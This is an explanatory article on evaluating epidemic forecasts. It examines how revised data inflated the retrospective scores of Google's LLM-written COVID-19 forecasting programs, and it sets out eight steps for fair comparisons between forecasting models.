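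Suppose ranks run from 0 for the worst program to 1 for the best, with $n = 100$ and $N = 400$. The best program has 18 descendants, so its value is $1 + 0.2/20 = 1.01$. A second program with a rank of 0.92 and no descendants has a value of $0.92 + 0.2/2 = 1.02$, so ERA rewrites the second program next.

Each COVID-19 search produced 2,000 programs, mostly with the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash. A program took 1.2 minutes to run on average, so running all 2,000 on a single processor would take about 40 hours.

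Aygün and colleagues also tested whether ERA's tree search was better than asking for many programs and keeping the best. On a flu forecasting task, the tree search cut the WIS from 107 to 93 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 92 to 73 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, but made almost no difference with Claude Sonnet 4.6 (85.0 against 84.6). These scores are all from the weeks ERA used to choose its programs, so they are better evidence of how well the search improves a score than of how well the programs forecast new weeks.

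### The test on the 2024–25 season

The test covered weekly COVID-19 hospital admissions in the 50 states, Washington DC and Puerto Rico, for the current week and the next three (horizons 0 to 3). ERA chose a program by its score over six weeks, and that program forecast the weeks that followed. The first search used reference dates from 5 October to 9 November 2024, and its chosen program forecast from 16 November. The window moved forward two weeks at a time, for a total of 14 searches. Aygün and colleagues named the combined result Google Retrospective.

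Google's AI-written forecasts had a mean WIS of 25.9, against 29.1 for the hub's ensemble, and also beat every individual model in the comparison. The paper's abstract also reports that ERA generated 14 models that outperformed the ensemble. Most were hybrids that ERA wrote after receiving a comparison of two existing methods. The best one combined an epidemic model with historical averages for the time of year.

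The evidence for those 14 models is thin because it comes from only three reference dates in April 2025. On those dates, the best hybrid scored 11.63, the ensemble 12.85 and Google Retrospective 14.39. Google Retrospective did best over the season but worse than the ensemble in the weeks used to judge the hybrids.

All the programs used each state's population and the admissions series as it stood on 1 May 2025. The last few forecasts must have used a later version, because the test dates run to 31 May. In the notation used earlier, a forecast issued on day $s$ should start from $x_w^{(s)}$, which is all the hub teams had, but most of the programs' forecasts started from $x_w^{(\text{1 May})}$.

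Those two versions can differ a lot because many hospitals report late, as they do with flu. CDC's *RSV Ensemble Forecasts* warns that late reporting could affect the forecasts.

Aygün and colleagues disclosed their choice in their methods section, writing that they were "ignoring potential differences in data available at the date of forecast". But in a supplement caption, they attribute the lower WIS to better accuracy "rather than statistical artifacts".

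A forecaster at the University of Virginia published a cautious blog post, *Single-cell analysis and infectious disease forecasting* (2025), in the same month as the preprint. He or she noted that agencies later fill in and correct their reports, that models with strong historical results had failed in real time, and that the system needed a live test. In Nature's *Peer Review File* (2026), the first referee wrote that public health was outside the reviewers' expertise and that they had not assessed the COVID-19 benchmark's validity in that field.

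### Sorting the forecasts by revision

In *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, Bracher and Funk (2026) set out to measure how much the revised data had helped Google's forecasts. Johannes Bracher also worked on the German hub's nowcasts. The Google team gave them the forecasts on request and has since put the data online.

They had noticed two clues in the published results. The first was that Google Retrospective cut the mean WIS from 73 to 49 for the reference date of 28 December 2024, and that date alone accounted for 28% of its total lead. Reports are especially prone to revision over the holidays. The second clue was that, in the charts for Washington DC and Puerto Rico, the ensemble's forecasts repeatedly started at a level that didn't match the data just before them, as one would expect if the forecasters had started from figures that CDC later changed.

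To test this, Bracher and Funk took 1,430 state-weeks, each covering one state or territory on one reference date, and measured how much the last figure available when the forecasts were due later changed. They sorted the state-weeks into five groups by the size of that revision and, in each group, divided Google Retrospective's mean WIS by the ensemble's. They did this once with revisions measured as percentages and once with revisions measured in number of admissions.

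| Change in last figure, % | Share of state-weeks | Relative WIS | Change in last figure, admissions | Share of state-weeks | Relative WIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 20% | 1.00 | 0–1 | 27% | 1.01 |
| 1–5 | 21% | 0.92 | 1–5 | 21% | 0.95 |
| 5–10 | 20% | 0.95 | 5–10 | 13% | 0.99 |
| 10–25 | 22% | 0.90 | 10–25 | 20% | 0.91 |
| Over 25 | 18% | 0.69 | Over 25 | 19% | 0.81 |
| All | 100% | 0.89 | All | 100% | 0.89 |

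Where the last figure barely changed, the two had about the same error. Where it changed by more than a quarter, Google Retrospective's error was 31% lower. Based on the rounded figures, these larger changes accounted for nearly half of its total lead, and state-weeks revised by more than 25 admissions accounted for about three-quarters.

The nine state-weeks with the largest revisions in admissions were 0.6% of the cases but produced about 20% of Google Retrospective's lead over the ensemble. In those nine, its mean WIS was 88 and the ensemble's was 189, a combined difference of $9 \times 101 = 909$ points. Google Retrospective's lead over the whole test was $1{,}430 \times 3.2 \approx 4{,}580$ points.

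Sorting the forecasts this way is not quite a controlled experiment. Holiday weeks are both heavily revised and hard to predict, so a better model might do well in them without any help from the revised data. A direct test would rerun ERA's programs on the data that was available each week, which Bracher and Funk did not do. Still, a generally better model should also have led where the data did not change, and Google Retrospective did not under either way of sorting.

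The tie in those weeks may even slightly overstate the program's skill. The hub teams didn't know in advance which figures would be revised. If they widened their ranges to allow for revisions, the extra width worsened their WIS even when no revision came. A program working from settled figures didn't need to widen its ranges for this.

Bracher and Funk conclude that leakage explains virtually all of the gain, but they still call it impressive to match the ensemble's performance. They say their manuscript will link to any reply from Aygün and colleagues, and the August 2026 version has no such link.

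Earlier tests found effects of similar size. Using finalised data as input also inflated the scores of US flu forecasts, and it improved Delphi's COVID-19 case forecasts by up to 10%.

### Which horizons gained most

Revised inputs should matter most at horizon 0, for the same reason that a perfect nowcast helped the nearest flu forecasts most.

The random-walk model used earlier for flu gives a rough idea of the sizes. Let $\sigma$ be the typical change in a week, and let the variance of the revision be $\rho\sigma^2$. At horizon $h$, the target is $h+1$ weeks after the last figure, so

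$$\text{error variance} = \begin{cases} (h+1)\,\sigma^2 & \text{with the final figure} \\ (h+1+\rho)\,\sigma^2 & \text{with the real-time figure.} \end{cases}$$

For well-calibrated forecasts of this kind, the WIS is proportional to the typical error. With $\rho = 0.6$, a typical revision is about three-quarters of a typical week's change, and two otherwise identical forecasters would differ like this:

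| Horizon | Error with final figure (in $\sigma$) | Error with real-time figure (in $\sigma$) | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.26 | 21% |
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.61 | 12% |
| 2 | 1.73 | 1.90 | 9% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 2.14 | 7% |
| All four | 6.15 | 6.92 | 11% |

I chose the value of $\rho$ to reproduce the 11% gain, so the table is not evidence for the re-analysis. It shows that revisions smaller than an ordinary week's change would be enough to give one of two equally good forecasters a lead of that size.

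Both papers average over all four horizons, so the published results cannot confirm the pattern by horizon. The pattern may be weaker than in the table if the models project the latest growth rate, though the German hub's results fit the random-walk version better. The Google forecasts are now public, so anyone could score each horizon separately.

Aygün and colleagues number the forecast horizons in two ways. Their text describes the current week and the three after it, but their table of data splits lists "1–4 weeks". These match if the table counts from the last published week.

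### What revised data do to an automated search

Revised data affected the design of ERA's programs, whereas in most retrospective tests they affect only an existing model. ERA's search scored thousands of programs on past weeks, using history that had already been corrected, and kept the best. These conditions favor a program that starts from the newest figure and puts a narrow range around it. A program that gives the newest figure less weight, or waits for a second week to confirm a jump, scores worse, although it might be safer for real-time forecasting.

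The language model could not have guarded against the use of revised data, because the researchers chose which version went into the table and a column of admissions doesn't show whether its last value is provisional. The final test and the six weeks used to choose programs both need the data as they stood at the time of each forecast. Otherwise, the search will select programs using revised data that forecasters would not yet have.

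The same problem affects another of ERA's results. Aygün and colleagues gave ERA the hub's short descriptions of eight existing models and asked it to rebuild them. Six of the eight rebuilt models scored better than the originals. But the originals had run live on provisional figures, while the rebuilt models used revised ones, so the better scores could come from the code, the data or both.

There may have been a second leak, which Bracher and Funk do not discuss. The first search chose its program on reference dates up to 9 November 2024, and forecasts from that date extend to the week ending 30 November. The first test forecasts, for reference date 16 November, covered the weeks ending 16 November to 7 December. If ERA scored all four horizons for every date, as the table of splits indicates, it chose the program partly by outcomes that the program then had to predict and that a forecaster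 in mid-November could not have known. The effect is probably small, since a program has to do well in 52 places at once, but it would also make the tie in unrevised weeks look better than it was.

### The live season of 2025–26

Google then entered the hubs in the 2025–26 season, filing forecasts of flu, COVID-19 and RSV before the outcomes. Martinson, Brenner and colleagues (2026) report the trial in *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search*. Nicholas Reich, who co-authored several of the hub and flu contest studies discussed earlier, was on the team.

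Google's entries appear in the hubs' own records. CDC's (2026) flu charts for 14 February include the model Google_SAI-FluEns, and Delphi's *Recent scores* (2026) tracks Google_SAI-Ensemble among the COVID-19 entrants. Delphi's page also has a section on the states with the largest recent data revisions, which Google's programs now had to handle, as did the other entrants' programs.

The system combined several AI-written models into an ensemble for each disease, and these ensembles consistently matched or beat the CDC hub ensembles. Google's announcement, *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)* (Dorfman and Brenner, 2026), sets the CDC ensembles' relative WIS to 1 and shows Google's forecasts with the best season average for all three viruses. Bracher and Funk agree that the model topped the leaderboard for all three. They call its live performance convincing and say their criticism does not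 cast doubt on the method itself.

RSV was a harder test in one way, because there was little past data to learn from. Martinson and colleagues report that the system handled this "cold start" well.

Google's researchers also ran retrospective experiments on the design of the search. Scoring programs on a logarithmic scale prevented reward hacking, in which a program raises its score without doing the task better. Large states dominate the WIS on raw counts, so a program could improve its score by fitting a few of them well and neglecting the other states. On a logarithmic scale, a 10% error counts about the same in Wyoming as in California. The system also had an automated judge that checked whether a program implemented the epidemiological theory it was supposed to use.

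In a live test, the system can't use revised data, because the revisions haven't happened yet, and the language model can't have seen the outcomes in its training text. The test doesn't show how the system will perform in other winters. The system beat CDC's flu ensemble, but so did several other models, as CDC's evaluation of that season ranked the ensemble 7th. Ranking first for three diseases in one season is much stronger evidence than beating the ensemble for one, although the data for all three cover the same period and many of the same hospitals.

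### Why both results can be right

The re-analysis and the live trial evaluated different systems. In 2024–25, ERA picked one program for each stretch of the season, and a program that does best over six weeks may have been partly lucky. In 2025–26, it averaged several programs of different kinds, and averages have regularly done well in the hubs. Bracher and Funk mention this change as one reason the live success does not contradict their findings.

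They also note that models' relative performance varies a great deal over time. A system could tie with the ensemble one year and beat it the next without any change in its method, especially since the ensemble changes as teams join and leave.

Bracher and Funk estimated how much of an 11% lead came from using revised data, while Martinson and colleagues measured how a later system did without it. The later system's live result therefore can't show that the earlier claim was right. If Google had submitted forecasts from the 2024–25 programs live, they might well have done worse than the ensemble, because the search had chosen those programs using data that had already been revised.

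## How to set up a fair comparison

A test on past dates can go wrong because of its inputs, its training data, the weeks it covers or the model itself. The eight steps below deal with each in turn, using one invented example.

A health agency publishes weekly hospital admissions. On the last day of week 11, its newest figure is 100, for week 10. The agency later revises this to 120. The final figures for weeks 11, 12 and 13 are 150, 180 and 200. A persistence baseline predicts 100 for all three weeks. A second model uses search data to estimate 145 for week 11 and repeats that number for weeks 12 and 13.

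### 1. Fix the issue date

All models need the same issue date and, if data arrive during the day, the same hour. A model run four days later than the others could already have the agency's first figure for week 11, and its smaller error for week 12 would come from the wait rather than a better method.

Archives usually record the day of a release but not the hour. In *Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions*, Ahmed (2026) designed a test for forecasts of revised economic data that treats each figure as available at the end of its release day. Ahmed also suggests repeating the test with every release dated one business day later. If the ranking of the models changes, the original ranking depended on same-day data that a real forecaster might have missed.

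### 2. Rebuild the information set

Each model should get the figures as they stood on the issue date, which in this example means 100 for week 10. The table shows the effect of giving the persistence baseline the revised figure of 120 instead.

| Target week | Final figure | Error from 100 | Error from 120 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 150 | 50 | 30 | 40% |
| 12 | 180 | 80 | 60 | 25% |
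| 13 | 200 | 100 | 80 | 20% |

Both columns use the same method, so the reduction comes entirely from hindsight. This kind of leakage explained virtually all of the apparent 11% lead of Google's AI-written COVID-19 forecasts.

Delphi offers free software for this step. Its epidatr package runs "as of" queries and can also download the full history of revisions. The epiprocess package stores that history and can rerun a calculation for a series of past dates, using only the versions available on each date. The epipredict package adds forecasting models. Its guide compares forecasts made from revised data with forecasts made from the data available at the time, and calls good results from revised data "a mirage". In March 2021, the real-time forecast for California started just above 10% of doctor visits, in line with the figures at the time. Later revisions lowered those figures, so the forecast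 made from revised data for the same date started at 5%.

A researcher using an archive should still confirm that no row has a version date after the issue date. epidatr's *V3/V4 to V5 Migration Guide* shows two queries for emergency department data as of 1 January 2025. The new function returns rows dated 27 December 2024, but the older function returns rows dated 13 September 2026.

Archives can also start too late. The same emergency department series covers weeks from October 2022, but its saved versions begin on 18 April 2024. The oldest saved version of a 2022 figure is therefore not its first release, and the archive can't show what forecasters knew in the winter of 2022–23.

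Some sources have no archive of past versions. For Canadian COVID-19 cases, Delphi rebuilt them from the change history of a public GitHub project (*Sliding version-unaware and version-aware ARX forecasters across dates*). Bracher and Funk point to EpiBenchmark, a new tool that downloads old versions and saves fixed copies so that others can repeat the scoring.

### 3. Name the version that counts as truth

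The example so far has used the settled figures as truth. Suppose instead that the evaluator uses first releases, and that these always contain five-sixths of the final count, like the 100 and 120 for week 10. The errors change a good deal:

| Target week | Settled figure | Persistence error | Nowcast error | First release | Persistence error | Nowcast error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 150 | 50 | 5 | 125 | 25 | 20 |
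| 12 | 180 | 80 | 35 | 150 | 50 | 5 |
| 13 | 200 | 100 | 55 | 167 | 67 | 22 |

The nowcast of 145 was almost exactly right about admissions in week 11, but against the first release it barely beats the baseline.

Delphi recommends always scoring against the most recent version of the data, because that is the outcome people care about. This is better for hospital planning, since patients need beds even when their cases are reported late. Scoring against first releases makes sense when someone has to act on the number as first published, and it can be done within days.

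Scoring against the most recent figures judges different weeks by different standards, because a figure from two years ago has had two years of revisions and last month's has had four weeks. Ahmed instead uses the value as it stood a fixed time after first publication, 180 days by default, and leaves out weeks that have not reached that age. Ahmed also keeps the first release as a separate target.

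When the target is a change, as with FluSight's trend categories, both figures must come from the same version of the data. If the earlier admissions figure was first released as 100 but is 120 in the version that gives the later figure as 150, admissions grew by 25%, not 50%.

Using revised data that wasn't available at the time doesn't always improve a model's score. In Ahmed's simulated data, revised inputs cut the mean absolute error for the settled value from 0.75 to 0.67, a difference that could be due to chance. When the target was the first released value, they raised the error from 0.98 to 1.17. The simulated agency's early errors persisted from month to month, so uncorrected past figures helped to predict the next uncorrected figure. Researchers therefore can't assume that leakage just gives every model a small advantage.

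### 4. Align the target weeks by calendar date

A model that starts from the nowcast may count week 11 as its last data point and call week 12 "1 week ahead". For the baseline, which starts from week 10, "1 week ahead" is week 11. Matching the two by label compares the model's error for week 12 (35) with the baseline's error for week 11 (50), a ratio of 0.70. When both forecast week 12, the errors are 35 and 80, a ratio of 0.44.

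Dropping incomplete recent data also lengthens the forecast horizon. In NFIDD's training course, leaving out the last 14 days turns a 14-day forecast into a 28-day one. Reporting delays lengthen the horizon even when modellers drop nothing. On 1 August 2020, the newest doctor-visit figure in Delphi's archive was for 25 July, so a 14-day forecast for 15 August had to reach 21 days past the data. The epipredict package has a setting that lengthens the horizon to allow for the delay. In its guide's example without that setting, a run for 6 April 2021 gives forecasts dated 3 April.

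### 5. Train only on outcomes already known

A model learns from past pairs of inputs and outcomes, and it should use only outcomes that somebody could have known on the issue date. If the agency first published an outcome on day $r$ and the figure takes $L$ days to settle, a model issued on day $s$ can train on the settled value only if

$$r + L \le s.$$

Suppose figures in the example settle three weeks after their first release. The figure for week 7 came out in week 8 and settled in week 11, so week 7 is the newest usable outcome for a forecast issued in week 11. A model that predicts two weeks ahead, in this case week 13, can learn from forecasts issued up to the end of week 5. A finished data file also contains the later outcomes, which are easy to include by mistake.

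Nowcasting models have the same restriction. Guan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Epidemic Analyses with Privacy-Preserving Integration of Sensitive Data*, train a neural network on past real-time figures, with the stable values as the correct answers. They use 40 to 43 weeks of data. If figures took eight weeks to become stable, a model issued at week 40 could properly learn from only the first 32 weeks.

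Researchers differ on which version of the training inputs to use. For each forecast date, McDonald and colleagues trained on the latest 21 days of a single snapshot of the data. Ahmed rebuilds every training input as it stood on its own past date. Neither approach leaks, but they can give different forecasts. Suppose admissions had been steady for months and the first release was always five-sixths of the final count. In several months of one snapshot, most of the inputs would be settled, so a model trained on them would learn that next week equals this week and forecast 100 from an input of 100. A model trained on first releases would learn to multiply by 1.2 and forecast 120 from the same input. Ahmed's approach matches the way forecasters use the model, but it needs a longer archive.

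### 6. Score all models on the same cases

Suppose model A submits forecasts for only the 20 quiet weeks of a 30-week season and has an average error of 10. Model B submits forecasts for all 30 weeks, with an average error of 8 in the quiet weeks and 60 in the ten weeks of the wave. B's overall average error is about 25, so it looks much worse than A, although its average error was lower in the 20 weeks that both models forecast.

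When many models each miss different weeks, few weeks may have a forecast from every model. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, compared pairs of models in the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub. For each pair, they divided one model's score by the other's, using only the forecasts that both models had made. A model's relative skill is the geometric mean of its ratios, so an average model gets 1.

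The rule for excluding data or forecasts should not depend on how well the models did. Bosse and colleagues removed about 13% of the weekly case figures because the hub had marked them as data anomalies. They also deleted a few absurd forecasts to keep their illustration clear, but they say a normal evaluation should count such forecasts against the model.

Choosing test weeks by their outcome is also misleading. In a test restricted to weeks when cases rose, a forecaster who always predicts a rise does very well. Splitting results into rising and falling periods, as McDonald and colleagues did, helps find a model's weaknesses but is a poor way to choose the best model.

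### 7. Report each horizon against a baseline with the same inputs

The nowcast's errors in the example are 5, 35 and 55. Dividing them by the errors of the baseline that starts from 100 gives the last column:

| Target week | Baseline error | Nowcast error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 50 | 5 | 0.10 |
| 12 | 80 | 35 | 0.44 |
| 13 | 100 | 55 | 0.55 |

Suppose another model misses week 13 by 40. Its error is eight times the nowcast's error of 5 for week 11, but week 13 was much harder to predict because admissions had moved twice as far from the last published figure. For week 13, the other model's ratio is 0.40 and the carried-forward nowcast's is 0.55, so the other model is better.

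Dividing by the baseline adjusts for how far admissions moved, but not for the data available to the models. The nowcaster had search data from week 11, and nobody had any from week 13. So the ratios of 0.10 and 0.40 don't show that the nowcaster is the better modeller. A single average over the three weeks, 0.41 for the nowcast, would hide the difference between the horizons.

The baseline has to use the same data version as the model. If a persistence forecast from the revised value of 120 is compared with one from the unrevised 100, the ratios of their errors are 0.60, 0.75 and 0.80, which look like skill. If the baseline also starts from 120, the ratio is exactly 1.

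A second baseline can separate the value of the nowcast from the value of the forecasting method. Suppose a model starts from a nowcast of 145 and predicts 170 for week 12 and 190 for week 13, each 10 too low. The ratios of its error to that of the baseline from 100 are 0.13 and 0.10. Against a baseline that repeats 145, the ratios are 0.29 and 0.18, and these measure what the model added to the nowcast. The perfect-nowcast experiment for US flu separated the two similarly, by changing the starting point and keeping the forecaster fixed.

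### 8. Allow for errors that are correlated across weeks and places

Successive forecasts tend to have similar errors because the periods they cover overlap. A forecast for week 13 made from week 10's figure misses any unexpected change in weeks 11, 12 and 13. The next forecast, for week 14 from week 11's figure, misses any in weeks 12, 13 and 14, so both are affected by changes in weeks 12 and 13. Thirty such forecasts therefore contain less information than 30 independent ones.

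The usual remedy is the Diebold–Mariano test, which economists introduced in 1995. Let $d_t$ be the difference between two models' scores in week $t$, and $\bar d$ its average over $n$ weeks. The test divides the average by a standard error that includes the correlation between nearby weeks:

$$\mathrm{DM} = \frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\gamma_j\right)}}.$$

Here $\gamma_0$ is the variance of the differences, $\gamma_j$ is the covariance between differences $j$ weeks apart, and $k$ is the number of weeks from the last known figure to the target. For long series, a test statistic beyond about ±2 is unlikely if the models are equally good. Diebold and Mariano proposed stopping the sum at $k-1$ because the errors of good forecasts made $k$ or more weeks apart come from different unexpected events. *Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts* (2022)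 applies this rule to economic forecasts, using no covariance terms for horizons under a year and one for longer horizons.

In the example, week 13 is three weeks past the last figure, so $k = 3$. If the differences have a correlation of 0.5 one week apart and 0.25 two weeks apart, the variance of their average is $1 + 2(0.5 + 0.25) = 2.5$ times what it would be if the weeks were independent. A season of 30 weeks then gives about as much information as 12 independent weeks.

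When errors are very strongly correlated, the test can miss real differences in accuracy. *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (2024) found that, at short horizons, the test failed to distinguish simple economic benchmarks from a more accurate model. A persistence baseline in an epidemic is a similar case, because its forecasts are too low every week while cases rise. So a model's failure to beat the baseline significantly does not show that the two are equally accurate.

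Places are correlated too, since a late holiday report or a new variant can affect many states in the same week. *Planetary Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) handles a similar problem for predictions by US county with two checks, and counts a difference as significant only if it passes both:

- **Sign-flip test.** The researchers group the counties' error differences by state, then randomly reverse the sign of whole states many times. If two models were equally good, the real average difference should look like one of these random results.
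- **Clustered bootstrap.** They repeatedly draw 48 states at random, allowing repeats, and recalculate the average difference each time. The range of results has to exclude zero.

Grouping by state accounts for similar errors in neighbouring counties, but not for a shock that hits every state at once. To account for such a shock, the test can draw whole blocks of consecutive weeks and keep all the places in each block together. Ahmed does this with six-month blocks. One flu season has only about one such block, so the test needs several seasons or shorter blocks. *Equal Predictive Ability Tests Based on Panel Data* (2020) offers a formal alternative that models shocks common to many countries, such as the global financial crisis.

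Comparing many models makes it more likely that at least one confidence range is wrong. A 90% range misses the true value one time in ten, so 25 independent ranges all contain their true values only about 7% of the time. The simulations in *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons* (2026) gave the same 7%. Wider ranges designed to cover all 25 scores together did so 87% of the time with 400 time points. This fell to about 69% with 100 time points and a method that allows for correlation over time, and an epidemic season has far fewer time points than that.

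Lauer and colleagues noted in 2020 that most disease forecasting papers ran no such tests and only compared average errors. They consider this comparison useful for choosing a model if the forecasts were truly prospective and the researchers made no other comparisons. McDonald and colleagues avoided formal significance claims in their main results and instead checked whether the findings held across many kinds of analysis.

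### Raw counts or logarithms?

Big outbreaks dominate an average WIS on raw counts, while a logarithmic scale compares percentage errors. The choice can reverse a ranking, as in this invented case:

| | Start of the wave (actual 40) | Peak (actual 1,000) | Average error, raw | Average error, log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.35 |
| Model B | 40 | 1,200 | 100 | 0.09 |

Model A predicted half the true count at the start of the wave but got the peak right. Model B got the start right but was 20% too high at the peak. A's error is a tenth of B's on raw counts but about four times B's on the log scale.

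Bosse and colleagues argue for scoring forecasts on the log scale because epidemics grow multiplicatively. The log error equals the error in the average growth rate multiplied by the length of the forecast. Scoring on raw counts penalizes overestimating the growth rate more than underestimating it by the same amount. In the European hub's data, ten times as many cases went with a WIS about 7.5 times as large for two-week-ahead forecasts, so a few large countries could dominate the average. Rescoring on the log scale changed the models' ranking, although the hub's ensemble stayed first.

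*Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020), which proposed the WIS for epidemic forecasts, favours the raw scale because that scale gives the most weight to the places and weeks with the most cases. This suits a national agency deciding where to send staff. The log scale is better for judging whether a model can detect a rise while numbers are still low. Because the two scales measure different things, it makes sense to report both and to name the main one before seeing any scores.

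Zeros have no logarithm, so anyone using the log scale has to decide how to handle them. Bosse and colleagues added 1 to every forecast and outcome. When they added only 0.001, the smallest countries got the most weight. They also warn against scoring raw counts and then taking the logarithm of the score, because this rewards overconfidence. In their simulation, a forecaster did best by reporting a spread of 0.9 when the true spread was 1.

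### Equal inputs or best inputs?

Giving every model the same inputs shows which method uses them best. Forecast hubs instead let teams choose their own data, so their comparisons show which forecast an official should rely on. The scores alone can't show whether a winning team had a better model, better data or both.

A researcher can measure the value of a data source by keeping the model fixed and adding only that source, as McDonald and colleagues did with their COVID-19 indicators. Their plain model, which used only past cases, was competitive with many of the top case forecasters in the US hub. This suggests that extra inputs explained little of the difference between good entries.

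More inputs can also make a forecast worse. *Assessing the utility of COVID-19 case reports as a leading indicator* tested forecasts of hospital admissions in California and Massachusetts. Adding cases by date of report made little difference. Adding cases by date of test improved the forecasts in many weeks but made them less accurate overall. So the "best inputs" have to be the ones that did best on earlier dates. Choosing them after seeing the test results leaks information from the test into the forecast.

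Both kinds of comparison are worth running when the data allow. In the example, the nowcaster's advantage in week 11 might disappear if the other model also got the search data, which would be a reason to buy the data rather than change the model.

### Pretraining exposure

All eight steps control what a researcher feeds into a model, but not what the model learned before the test. Large AI models come with *weights*, the numbers fixed during training on huge collections of text or data. If a developer trained the model after the issue date, its training data may include the outcomes it is supposed to predict. Rebuilding the old data versions doesn't remove this problem, which is called pretraining exposure.

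*EpiEvolve* (2026) tests AI agents that predict weekly trends in COVID-19 hospital admissions from June 2021 to December 2022. The test releases outcomes to the agents only after a delay, as in real life. But the data used to train a language model in 2025 probably included reports that the Omicron variant filled hospitals in January 2022. The model could use those reports to predict that rise, and its score would then overstate how well it could predict a future one.

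Models trained on numbers have the same problem. Ahmed discusses Chronos-2, a general forecasting model that Amazon trained on many existing series. Its developers list the datasets, but a dataset's name doesn't show which series, weeks or data versions the model saw. Ahmed separates three kinds of test:

- **Past dates, unknown overlap.** The score mixes skill with possible memory, and nobody can tell how much of each.
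- **Past dates, screened for overlap.** The researchers remove series that they know were in the training data. This reduces the risk, but only as far as the records are complete.
- **Future dates, frozen weights.** The researchers fix the model, file its predictions and wait. The weights can't contain outcomes that don't exist yet.

Using an older model partly solves the problem of testing on outcomes the model saw in training. Weights released in 2023 can't contain data from the winter of 2025–26, but a researcher who tests them on that winter already knows how it went, and may choose the model, prompt or settings accordingly. Only a prospective test, with forecasts recorded before the outcomes are known, avoids both problems.

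In a prospective test, the weights and software have to stay fixed, because a provider may update an online model without notice. Any later fitting must follow the rule on known outcomes. Ahmed recommends storing a digital fingerprint and a timestamp of each prediction before the outcome comes out. A forecast hub already timestamps each prediction, which is one reason Bracher and Funk advise researchers to test new models there in real time.

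A prospective test of ten winters takes ten years, while a retrospective test can cover them in an afternoon. Most researchers will therefore still use past dates to develop a model and choose its settings, then fix both and test them live in the next season.
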